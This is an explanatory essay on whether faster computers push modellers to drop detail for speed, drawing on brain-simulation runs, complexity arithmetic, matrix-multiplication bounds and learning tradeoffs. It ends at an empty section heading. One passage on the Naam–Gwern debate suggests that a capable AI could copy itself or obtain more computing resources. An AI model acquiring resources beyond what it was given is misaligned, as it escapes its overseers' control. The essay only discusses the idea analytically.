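# Whether faster hardware leads programmers to trade detail for speed in simulating intelligence

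## The claim and what it would take to test it

Computer models of the brain differ in how much detail they include. Some simulate the voltage along the branches of individual nerve cells, while others reduce a region of many millions of cells to a few numbers. More detailed models need more calculation, so what modellers could attempt has always depended on the computers available.

Those computers have become much faster. The fastest machine in the first TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, in June 1993, performed 59.7 billion arithmetic operations per second on a standard test, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. The leader in November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, performed 2.198 quintillion, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The top speed increased about 37 million times in 33 years.

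Even so, nobody has run a human brain in detail. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) came close in size, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) on LineShine. But each of their neurons is little more than a running total that rises with incoming signals, leaks away over time and sets off a spike when it reaches a threshold. The synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. One of the most detailed large models covers only a mouse's cortex. GeekWire reported in November 2025 that it has nearly 10 million neurons, each split into hundreds of connected compartments, and that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to compute one second of activity.

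AI systems that work are not designed to reproduce nerve cells. A unit in a typical artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. Real neurons do much more. According to Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026), Israeli and Dutch researchers used computer models to show that single human neurons can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals.

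One explanation, which holds that this was to be expected, combines three claims. The limits claim is that the computation needed for brute-force simulation grows faster than hardware improves. The shortcut claim is that those limits lead programmers to leave out detail to gain speed or scale. The timing claim is that people discover many techniques, or come to find them obvious, only after the hardware those techniques need is common. The opposing abundance claim is that cheap computing reduces the need for shortcuts, so programmers keep detail or add more.

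The discussion goes back to a September 2010 open thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. A contributor planning a longer post on AI asked for an example of a really good computer technology that people thought of only once the processing power it needed was trivial. Readers suggested the spreadsheet, the mouse and peer-to-peer file sharing, among others, and one sorted software by whether the idea came before, with or long after affordable hardware. Another, after five minutes without finding an example, thought it much more plausible that hardware was the bottleneck, though this is thin evidence.

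The claim also bears on an older argument, which Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. The argument is that computing power beyond that of the human brain will soon be cheap, and that software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades. If people tend to come up with ideas soon after they have machines that can run them, the second step seems more likely to be true. Critics usually attack that step, as Sandberg (2010) observed in *Why early singularities are softer*.

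### Detail, speed and two kinds of saving

Detail means how much of the target system a program represents, measured by its number of variables, its resolution in space and time, or its digits per number. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) grades brain models on seven dimensions of detail: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the capacity of connections to change, the realism of each neuron, the chemical signals that modulate activity, and resolution in time. A model can be detailed in one dimension and not in another. CerebroSim has as many neurons as a human brain, but they are all of a very simple kind, and it draws their individual connections at random within constraints taken from brain scans. The mouse-cortex model has elaborate neurons but about nine thousand times fewer of them, so asking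 which model is more detailed makes little sense without specifying the dimension.

Speed can also mean either the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second (FLOP per second) or the amount of time a simulation covers per second of real time. An increase in the first does not necessarily produce a proportional increase in the second. On a benchmark that uses memory less regularly than the standard one, LineShine reaches 22 quadrillion operations per second, a hundredth of its headline figure, according to TOP500 (2026). CerebroSim sustained 24.44 quadrillion, about 1 percent of the theoretical peak of the processors it used. This is partly because neurons communicate in tiny messages. CerebroSim's messages averaged 357 bytes, while the network's links come near full capacity only with packets of several thousand bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware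 bottlenecks for simulating brains of mammalian size are now memory and the connections between processors, and no longer raw processing power.

Brute force means computing every element or possibility directly, without exploiting structure to skip work. Summing the whole numbers from one to a million by brute force takes about a million additions. But the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,001, as do the second and second-to-last, and there are 500,000 such pairs, so a single multiplication gives 500,000,500,000. This is an exact speed-up because it gives the same answer with less work. A lossy shortcut would be to add only every thousandth number and multiply the result by a thousand, which takes a thousandth of the additions but gives an answer about 0.1% too high.

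Real programs mix lossy shortcuts with exact speed-ups. CerebroSim takes a lossy shortcut by treating a branching nerve cell as one unit, but it also delivers spikes faster without losing biological detail. Signals in a brain take time to travel, and the program uses that delay to bundle messages and send them early, without changing the simulated time at which each takes effect. In tests, this improved the whole program's performance by 59 to 262 percent over standard communication routines.

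Sometimes an exact speed-up depends on an earlier lossy one. Feng and colleagues also avoided storing the simulated synapses by having the program regenerate each one from a random seed when needed. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the baseline in a smaller test. The regenerated synapses are identical every time, so this step loses no detail. But it works only because the synapses were already random and fixed. If the simulated brain learned, the program would have to store the changes.

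### Simulation and emulation

How much a lossy shortcut matters depends on what the model is for. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues take this distinction from a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so a close match to the writing is weak evidence that the model works like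 the writer's brain.

Richer recordings narrow that gap but do not change its nature. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. By these definitions, a model that learns to reproduce recordings counts as a simulation until someone separately shows that its inner workings resemble the brain's.

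The words "at a chosen level" also matter, because a program could count as an emulation at the level of whole cells and still leave out everything that happens among the molecules. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so for many shortcuts nobody can say how much was lost.

### How the claims come apart

People often make the limits, shortcut and timing claims together, but any one of them can be true while the others are false. When a full calculation needs more computing power than programmers have, they can cut detail, but they can also choose a smaller target, accept a slow run or look for an exact speed-up. The mouse-cortex team kept its hundreds of compartments per neuron and accepted a smaller, slower simulation. If every team did the same, using methods already decades old and adding no detail from one machine to the next, the limits claim would be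 true and the other three false.

The shortcut claim requires only a temporary hardware limit. Even if hardware improves every year, a programmer with a deadline will still cut detail to fit the machine in the office. The timing claim requires no such limit. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out soon after the machines themselves and did its calculations without cutting detail. The earlier obstacle was that too few people had a computer on their desks.

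The abundance claim could be true by itself if hardware improved faster than simulations' computing needs grew, and programmers used the extra capacity to add detail with methods they had long known. It could also be true alongside the limits claim, since each new machine might let modellers add a little more detail even if a complete emulation stayed out of reach. Some modellers plan to keep adding detail in this way. In the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the mouse cortex, says the long-term goal is to build whole-brain models, eventually human ones, with all the biological detail the institute is uncovering. The abundance claim conflicts directly with the shortcuts claim, but even these could both be right about different fields, or about different kinds of detail within one field.

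Faster hardware can also make no difference to how well a program performs. In the 1990s and early 2000s, some of the strongest Go programs relied on hand-coded knowledge and played no better on a faster processor, according to the LessWrong post *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*. That changed in the second half of the 2000s with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games. Each doubling of computing power then improved play by a roughly constant amount.

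### Faster machines or larger ambitions

The gap between what a machine can do and what a programmer wants from it forces the programmer to cut detail. Faster hardware by itself narrows that gap, so a very simplified model running on a very fast machine does not show that the speed caused the simplification. The gap widens only if ambitions grow faster than the hardware does, which may well happen, because programmers can consider bigger projects on a bigger machine.

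LineShine is about five times as fast as Fugaku on the standard test. A machine like that could have brought the same detailed model of a mouse's cortex a good deal closer to real time. The CerebroSim team instead chose a model with roughly nine thousand times as many neurons and nearly four thousand times as many synapses as the mouse model, and a fivefold gain in speed could not have made that possible at the same level of detail. The two teams had different purposes, so the comparison illustrates the gap between the gain in speed and the growth in model size but doesn't prove what caused either team's choice.

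Researchers may want to run a model many times as well as make it larger, and a machine that can handle one run may not handle a thousand. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of one family of simplified models, says models that track every spike, even when feasible, are poorly suited to repeated runs with different settings and to fitting to individual subjects. It concludes that the growing power of these detailed models does not remove the need for reduced ones. A review of reduced models could be expected to find a use for them, but it is hard to dispute that repeated runs multiply the computation needed.

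People also leave out detail for reasons other than speed. Feng and colleagues left out learning because the biological evidence was too weak to set the parameters across a whole brain, and Arkhipov told GeekWire that better models of the mouse cortex would need much more data than anyone has. A faster computer would not have solved either problem. An AI engineer who never set out to model a nerve cell has not traded its detail for speed either. An example supports the shortcut claim only if it shows that someone wanted the detail, could have supplied it, and dropped it to save computing time.

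### What each claim predicts

| Claim | What we should observe if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Costs rise so steeply with size or resolution that a much faster machine extends the reach of brute force only a little | Full-detail runs of the intended target become routine as machines improve |
| Shortcut | Programmers who hit a cost limit drop detail they could have included, and gain speed or scale by it | They shrink the target, wait or find exact speed-ups instead |
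| Timing | Techniques appear, or win acceptance, after suitable hardware has spread | Inventors work techniques out well before machines can run them usefully |
| Abundance | With the target held fixed, programs gain detail as computing gets cheaper | Detail stays flat or falls although the target is the same and the machines are faster |

The most direct test of the limits claim is to calculate how the amount of computation required grows and compare that with the growth of hardware. For the shortcut and abundance claims, there is a long record of what modellers did with each new generation of machines, in brain research and also in weather forecasting and protein modelling, where predictions can be checked against measurements. But hardware and modellers' ambitions grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate in the record. Controlled experiments can separate some of these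 effects by running old and new programs on both small and large machines, though they measure performance and not why a programmer chose one method over another. AI models offer a more recent test, because their designers have cut the number of digits in the arithmetic and the number of comparisons between words, and have measured how much each cut reduced accuracy.

Comparing laboratories that have many chips with those that have few comes closest to varying the hardware while keeping the goal the same. Testing the timing claim requires case histories that record when someone first described a technique, when a machine could first run it, and when such machines became common. Old forecasts are useful because forecasters committed themselves, before they could know the outcome, to a view of how hardware, brain simulation and AI were connected.

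## What cost arithmetic says about faster machines

How much a faster machine helps depends on how quickly the number of steps a program takes grows with the size of the problem. If a program takes n² steps on a problem of size n, a machine ten times as fast can finish a problem √10, or about 3.16, times as large in the same time. If the program takes 2ⁿ steps, each extra unit of size doubles the work, so the faster machine adds only about 3.3 units to the largest size the program can handle, whatever that size was. OpenDSA's *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures*, an online textbook, gives the example of a program whose largest problem size in an hour rises from 1,000 to 1,003.

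| Steps needed for size n | Gain in size on a machine 10 times as fast | Gain on a machine 37 million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10 times | 37 million times |
| n log n | Nearly 10 times, for large n | About 9 million times, starting from n = 250 |
| n² | 3.16 times | About 6,100 times |
| n³ | 2.15 times | About 330 times |
| 2ⁿ | 3.3 units more | 25 units more |

The tenfold figures come from *The Design and Analysis of Computer Algorithms*, a 1974 textbook by Alfred Aho, John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman. The last column applies the same rule to the growth in the top supercomputer's speed since 1993. Constant factors don't change these gains. Chalmers' *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* points out that a program that needs 20n steps can handle a problem only half as large as one that needs 10n, but the faster machine lets both handle problems ten times as large as before.

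Aho, Hopcroft and Ullman wrote that the enormous increase in computing speed makes efficient algorithms more important, in a passage that *On the speed of Algorithms and Faster Hardware* (2014) reproduces. They assumed that each step takes one millisecond. In a minute, a program that needs n³ steps can then solve a problem of size 39, and one that needs n² steps can solve a problem of size 244, about six times as large. On a machine ten times as fast, the sizes rise to 84 and 774, and the second is about nine times the first.

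Judging the limits claim requires knowing which row of the table applies. A brain simulation that updates every synapse at every time step belongs in the top row, because its work grows roughly in proportion to the number of synapses, although communication between processors adds overhead. At a fixed level of detail, going from a mouse's cortex to a human brain therefore multiplies the work by a large but fixed factor. At the pace of improvement from Fugaku, the leader in 2020, to LineShine, supercomputers would take 34 years to become 9,000 times faster, which is enough to cover the difference in neurons.

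Finer detail can require much more computation. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many points, and if the time step has to shrink in proportion, the work increases sixteenfold. A machine 37 million times as fast could then run a grid only 78 times finer. Exact simulation of interacting quantum particles is generally harder still, because the work on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the number of particles. The limits claim is therefore much stronger for brute-force simulation at the level of molecules than at the level of cells.

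### The best level of detail on a given budget

The table treats size as the only thing a programmer can choose. Someone designing a simulation also chooses how much detail to give each element, and a small model shows how the two choices interact. Let n be the number of elements, such as neurons, and d the number of variables for each. The machine can handle C variables in the time available, so d·n = C. The error has two parts, one from simplifying each element and one from including too few of them:

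error = a·d^(−α) + b·n^(−β)

All four constants are positive. A larger α means that extra detail reduces the error faster, and a larger β means the same for extra elements. Replacing n with C/d leaves a formula in d alone:

error = a·d^(−α) + b·C^(−β)·d^β

The first term falls as d increases and the second rises. The error is lowest where the two changes cancel, which happens when α·a·d^(−α) = β·b·C^(−β)·d^β. Solving for d, and then for n, gives:

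best d = (αa/βb)^(1/(α+β)) · C^(β/(α+β))

best n = (βb/αa)^(1/(α+β)) · C^(α/(α+β))

Both exponents of C are positive, so a programmer who wants the lowest error will use a faster machine to increase both detail and size. If all four constants equal 1 and the budget is a million variables, the best choice is 1,000 elements with 1,000 variables each, which gives an error of 0.002. With a budget a hundred times larger, the best choice is 10,000 elements with 10,000 variables each, and the error falls to 0.0002.

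Now suppose the new project must include a million elements, perhaps because it models a whole brain. The number of elements has grown a thousandfold but the budget only a hundredfold, so each element gets 100 variables, a tenth as many as before. The error is about 0.01, five times as large as on the old machine. By this measure the project is a mistake, and it makes sense only if the larger model can show something a small one could not at any level of detail, such as activity spreading between distant regions.

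Requiring a longer or faster run has the same effect as requiring a larger simulation. If the mouse-cortex team had required real-time speed on the same machine, it would have had as little as 1/32 of the computation for each simulated second. In general, detail has to fall only if the required size, duration or speed grows faster than the machine's computing power.

The shortcut claim and the abundance claim are both true in this model. At any computing budget, the best choice leaves out some detail, because a programmer who used the whole budget on detail could simulate only one element. But the best amount of detail rises with the budget.

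The increase in detail may be too slow to notice. If α is 2 and β is one half, the best use of a computing budget 100,000 times larger is to have 10,000 times as many elements but only ten times as much detail in each. Detail also increases more slowly if the computation it requires rises more steeply. If the computation were d³·n and both exponents were 1, a hundredfold budget would raise the best detail and the best size by a factor of only about 3.2 each. But a brain has a fixed number of neurons. Once a model has that many, as CerebroSim does, extra computing power can go only into detail, longer runs or more runs.

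Another assumption of the model is that more detail always helps. Extra variables help only if someone knows what values they should have, and when data are limited, they can make predictions worse.

### Why a cruder method can give a better answer

Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, studied a similar choice in machine learning, with limits on both data and computing time. A learning program picks a function from some family of functions by adjusting it to fit examples. Its predictions on new cases fall short of the best possible predictions for three reasons:

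- Approximation error arises because even the best function in the family may be a poor match for the real relationship.
- Estimation error arises because a limited set of examples may point to the wrong function in the family.
- Optimisation error arises because the program may stop before it has found the function that fits the examples best.

A larger family of functions reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error, which more examples can reduce. Stopping early increases the optimisation error but saves time. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale when the number of examples is the limit, so the program has time to make the optimisation error negligible. They call it large-scale when computing time is the limit. Finding the best fit may then waste time that the program could have used to process more examples. The fit to the examples only estimates how well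 the function will do on new cases, so optimising the fit far beyond the accuracy of that estimate gains little.

The effect is clearest when comparing gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent. Gradient descent uses all the examples to calculate each adjustment to the function, while stochastic gradient descent uses a single example chosen at random. Its steps are erratic, but with a million examples it can take a million steps with the computation that ordinary gradient descent needs for one.

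To get within a distance ρ of the best fit, gradient descent needs on the order of κ·log(1/ρ) steps and the stochastic method about ν·κ²/ρ. Here κ measures how unevenly the error surface curves in different directions, and ν measures how much the right adjustment varies between examples. Suppose there are a million examples, κ and ν are both 10, and we ignore the constants omitted from the formulas. Gradient descent gets within a thousandth of the best fit in 69 steps, each using all the examples, so it processes 69 million. The stochastic method uses one example per step and processes a million, equivalent to a single pass through the data. To get within a millionth, gradient descent processes 138 million examples and the stochastic method a billion. The stochastic method is cruder, but it requires less computation when a rough fit is good enough. Gradient descent requires less when the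 program needs a precise fit.

Bottou and Bousquet concluded that stochastic methods predict best on large-scale problems, although they are the worst at optimisation. Their proofs compare upper bounds on error for very large problems, and cover only functions that are linear in their parameters and have a single lowest point of error. Neural networks don't meet those conditions, but the same pattern has appeared in practice. In *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal used case studies that included deep neural networks, and described stochastic gradient methods as central to large-scale learning, where conventional methods typically falter.

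A faster machine could make this shortcut either less useful or more so. If the number of examples stays the same, computing time eventually stops being the limit and the program can optimise precisely, as the abundance claim would suggest. But Bottou and Bousquet observed that nearly every computer produces data, so the amount of data grows in proportion to computing power. Time then stays scarce however fast the machines become. The shortcut gives up some precision in optimisation, but the time it saves can go into more examples or a richer family of functions.

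### Exact speed-ups and where they end

Programmers who run out of computing power don't have to give up anything if they can find a better algorithm. Virginia Tech's *An Example of the Importance of Algorithms* compares methods for solving Poisson's equation, which gives, for example, the electric potential produced by a set of charges. On a cubic grid with 1,000 points along each side, a computer doing a billion operations per second would take 31,700 years with Gaussian elimination and 44.6 minutes with an iterative method from 1955. The iterative method is about 370 million times faster, which is ten times the gain in the top supercomputer's speed since 1993.

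Virginia Tech's table also lists 0.07 seconds for a method based on the fast Fourier transform. This must be a mistake, because the grid has a billion points and the assumed machine would need a second to do just one operation per point. If the number of operations grows as n³ log n, rather than the n² log n in the table, the method takes about 70 seconds, which is still a large saving in time.

Matrix multiplication shows how far exact speed-ups can go, and neural networks spend much of their computing time on it. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to cut each matrix into four blocks and multiply them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. The same method works inside each block, so doubling n makes the work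 seven times larger instead of eight, and the total grows as about n^2.81. For n = 1,024, halving the matrices ten times reduces the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million, but requires more additions.

Over the following decades researchers lowered the exponent to 2.371339, which *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives as the previous upper bound. Many hoped the true value was 2, the lowest possible because the result has n² entries. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021).

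The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that this exponent is achievable over the complex numbers, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a proof that works over every field, meaning every number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On November 24 OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better, and formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the network would be smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster algorithm cannot exist.

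The result also shows that multiplying n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 up. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, against a trillion for the usual method, so no exact general method can reduce the count by more than a factor of 2,000 at that size. If the number of operations grows as n³, a machine ten times as fast can multiply matrices 2.15 times as large in the same time. With the best possible exponent, 9/4, the figure is 2.78, and for very large matrices no exact general algorithm can raise it. To do better, a programmer has to accept an approximate answer or exploit something special about the matrices, such as many zeros.

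In practice the limit comes sooner, because an exponent leaves out constant factors. If one method takes n³ steps and another takes a million times n^2.25, the second is faster only when n exceeds 100 million. A matrix that large has 10 quadrillion entries and would fill 80 million gigabytes at eight bytes each. The million is only an illustration, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reports enormous constants for the explicit algorithm it constructs, whose exponent comes as close to 9/4 as desired, and calls the algorithm "galactic".

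Pass's construction helps explain where the constants come from. Its basic step gets c + 2 results from c polynomial multiplications by making the unwanted terms cancel when the program adds up the products. By Pass's formula, the exponent it can approach is about 2.367 for c = 10, barely better than the old record, and 2.261 for c = 100. Getting close to these values takes many variables and many rounds, all of which go into a fixed pattern of blocks that the algorithm applies repeatedly. Maier expects no change to practical computing.

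Other exact algorithms have also reached their theoretical limits, and *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) gives this as one explanation for a slowdown in the discovery of better ones. Slow progress may have pushed researchers towards approximation, but approximation may equally have drawn them away from exact methods.

### The complexity objection to powerful AI

The writer Ramez Naam has used this kind of arithmetic to argue that AI will not improve itself explosively. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard. The computation needed by the fastest methods grows with the square of the problem's size, and these methods are also the most limited and least accurate. A trillionfold increase in computing lets them handle problems a million times larger,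 which is a large improvement, but if a method's computation doubles with each unit added to the problem, the same increase allows only about 40 more units.

Naam extends the argument to AI by analogy. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself.

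The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Naam's calculation makes no sense as a model of progress, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100 percent as intelligent. The calculation also holds computing resources fixed, though a capable AI could obtain more. Small advantages can have large effects too. Gwern calculates that the 2016 chess program Komodo would win about 94 percent of single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, based on their ratings, and 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

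Gwern's main reply is that the theorems describe exact, general solutions in the worst case, and real tasks seldom require such solutions. The computation needed for learning may not grow steeply anyway. Brains learn from a constant stream of sensations on a limited supply of sugar, which Bottou and Bousquet took as a sign that some learning algorithms have computing times that grow roughly in proportion to the data.

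This is a good answer to the claim that complexity rules out powerful AI, but in making it Gwern concedes much of the limits claim and gives evidence for the shortcut claim. Several of the workarounds Gwern lists, such as randomised methods that are occasionally wrong and approximations that come close to the best answer, give up exactness to save computation. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the largest case Gwern mentions as solved exactly has 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, about 22 times as many, researchers had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible.

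## How brain modellers have used faster machines

Brain modellers have to choose an equation for the neuron, and some equations take several hundred times as much computation as others. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, compared 11 of them by how many arithmetic operations each takes to simulate one neuron for a millisecond and which of 20 firing patterns seen in real neurons it can produce.

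### From integrate-and-fire to branching cells

The cheapest model, the integrate-and-fire neuron, has a single variable, the voltage v across the cell's membrane. With v measured from its resting level, the equation is

dv/dt = I − kv

where I is the incoming current and kv is the leak. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets v. With steps of one millisecond, an update takes four operations and one comparison with the threshold, so five in all. Such a neuron can fire steadily, and faster when the input is stronger, but it can't fire in bursts, respond after a delay or change its threshold. Izhikevich advised modellers to avoid it unless they wanted to prove something mathematically.

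His own model adds a second variable, u, for the cell's recovery after a spike:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program resets it to c and adds d to u. With suitable values of a, b, c and d, the model can produce all 20 patterns, and it takes 13 operations to simulate one millisecond. It leaves out the ion channels that carry current through the membrane, so an experimenter can't measure the four constants directly in a cell.

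The four equations of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, describe the voltage and the opening and closing of the sodium and potassium channels. Because the model reproduces the shape of each spike, the program has to take steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Each step takes 120 operations, or 1,200 per millisecond. That is 240 times as many as for the integrate-and-fire neuron, because the steps are a tenth as long and each takes 24 times as many operations.

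All three are point neurons, which ignore the cell's shape. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and often its own channels, so activity can differ between branches. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, two to five compartments may often be enough to capture how the branches and the cell body affect each other, though some models have thousands. Even the most detailed of these models leave out individual molecules. Simulations of the atoms in an ion channel cover a few microseconds at most, while channels can take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

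Izhikevich's paper is direct evidence for the claim that modellers trade detail for speed. He estimated that a modeller could run only tens of connected Hodgkin–Huxley neurons in real time, but thousands of simpler ones. The detailed equations had been available for half a century, but he left out the ion channels to save operations. He also thought that many modellers had simplified too far, since eight more operations per millisecond would give them realistic firing patterns.

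Izhikevich was recommending his own model, and the ranking depends on how much accuracy the modeller wants. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that his model needs 10 to 40 operations per millisecond in coarse runs, but hundreds or thousands with shorter steps or higher accuracy. In some later tests, with each model tuned to balance computation against accuracy, the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more efficient than Izhikevich's.

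### The arithmetic for a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Multiplying the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for a millisecond by 1,000 and then by 86 billion gives the number of operations per second a machine would need to update them all in real time.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for 86 billion neurons | What the model leaves out |
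|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 430 trillion | Bursts, delayed spikes, changing thresholds |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.1 quadrillion | Ion channels |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 103 quadrillion | The cell's branches |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 3,450 | 297 quadrillion | Most of the branching |

The first three counts come from Izhikevich, and the last comes from the data behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report. Japan's Earth Simulator, one of the fastest machines of 2004, performed 41 trillion operations per second. At that speed, simulating one second of activity would have taken about 10 seconds with integrate-and-fire neurons and 42 minutes with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. LineShine's headline speed is seven times what is needed to simulate even the five-compartment neurons in real time.

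These figures exclude synapses, which outnumber neurons by about 2,000 to one. The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) adds them, using Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for five-compartment neurons and for synapses whose strength briefly rises or falls with use. The total comes to 14 quintillion operations per second. Synapses account for 98 percent of that, so simplifying only the neurons would save at most 2 percent.

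Programs can avoid much of the work of simulating synapses without losing any detail. When a synapse's variables decay along a known curve between spikes, a program can skip thousands of steps and calculate the exact state when the next spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, this cuts the computation for each synapse from 80,000 operations per second to about 100. Total computation falls only about 44-fold because the neurons still need an update at every step, and the post's estimate of the gain in practice is 10 to 50 times. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to speed up this way because their voltage changes continuously. Modellers who choose a simpler neuron can use this exact method more widely.

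*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, estimates the computing speed needed to emulate a human brain at several levels of detail.

| What the model represents | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, each treated as a unit | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Compartments and ion channels | 10²² |
| Small molecules used in the cell's chemistry | 10²⁵ |
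| Proteins | 10²⁶ |
| States of groups of linked proteins | 10²⁷ |
| Where those groups are in the cell | 10³⁰ |

LineShine, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, is just fast enough to simulate a brain at the level of spiking neurons. Including compartments and ion channels would require a machine about 4,500 times as fast, which would take a little over 30 years to reach at the pace of improvement since 2020. The estimates support the claim about limits if an emulation needs molecular detail, but they don't show whether it does.

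Sandberg and Bostrom gave one reason to think useful detail has a limit. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow and no model could follow a particular brain's exact course for long. They proposed accepting errors smaller than the brain's own random noise.

### Two decades of large simulations

In 2005 Izhikevich ran a network with slightly more neurons than a human brain on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The synapses were too numerous to store, so the program regenerated them as it ran, as CerebroSim did two decades later. Modellers willing to wait could therefore match the human brain's neuron count long before supercomputers reached their present speed.

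| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Nearly 1 quadrillion | Point neuron, Izhikevich's type | 4.3 million |
| IBM, mouse scale, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Point neuron | 10 |
| K computer, Japan, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 2,400 |
| Human scale on 14,000 graphics processors, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | About 120 |
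| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 |

Human-scale simulations became less detailed as machines improved. The 2024 simulation had about as many neurons as Izhikevich's but a twentieth as many synapses, and it used the simpler neuron model that he had told modellers to avoid. It ran about 36,000 times faster than his. A simulation that takes 50 days to model one second is of little use for experiments, so modellers had good reason to use the extra computing power for speed.

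By contrast, the later of the two mouse-scale simulations added detail and ran more slowly. The two models have similar numbers of neurons, but IBM's treated each neuron as a single point, while the one run on Fugaku 18 years later divides each into hundreds of compartments. The newer model covers 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers led the work with the Allen Institute. It runs about three times slower than IBM's did. This is what the abundance claim predicts when the size of the target stays the same, although the two models came from different teams with different aims.

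Detailed models have also grown. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The Fugaku model had roughly 300 times as many. Both models divided each cell into many compartments, so most of the growth over that decade was in the number of neurons. Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

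Researchers have used Fugaku for both detailed and simpler models. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that operates the machine, presented a simulation of about 86 billion neurons at Expo 2025 in Osaka. Arkhipov estimates that a detailed model of a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the whole of Fugaku. Simulating one second of its activity would take more than five hours if the time grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Fugaku could hardly hold a human brain at that level of detail, so a simulation of 86 billion neurons on it must use simpler ones.

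More recent human-scale projects, including CerebroSim, still use simple neurons. Futurism reported that a German-led team had shown that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex. The team had yet to run the full simulation.

Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers behind the JUPITER project, said it was now clear that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". If he is right, modellers have a reason to give up detail for size, because a small network, however detailed, may be unable to do what a large one does.

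Modellers can trade the density of connections as well as size and detail within the cell. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex with only 3.5 million neurons but more than 42 billion synapses. That is about 12,000 synapses per neuron, compared with about 1,200 in CerebroSim. The hemisphere model's designers saved computation by leaving out neurons, representing each region by a small patch, but kept the connections within each patch dense.

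Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that models were usually far simpler than the systems they represented, with exceptions such as models of the small circuits that control a lobster's stomach and a lamprey's swimming. Since then, modellers have used faster machines to run simple models more quickly and to make detailed ones larger.

### Small brains and spare computing power

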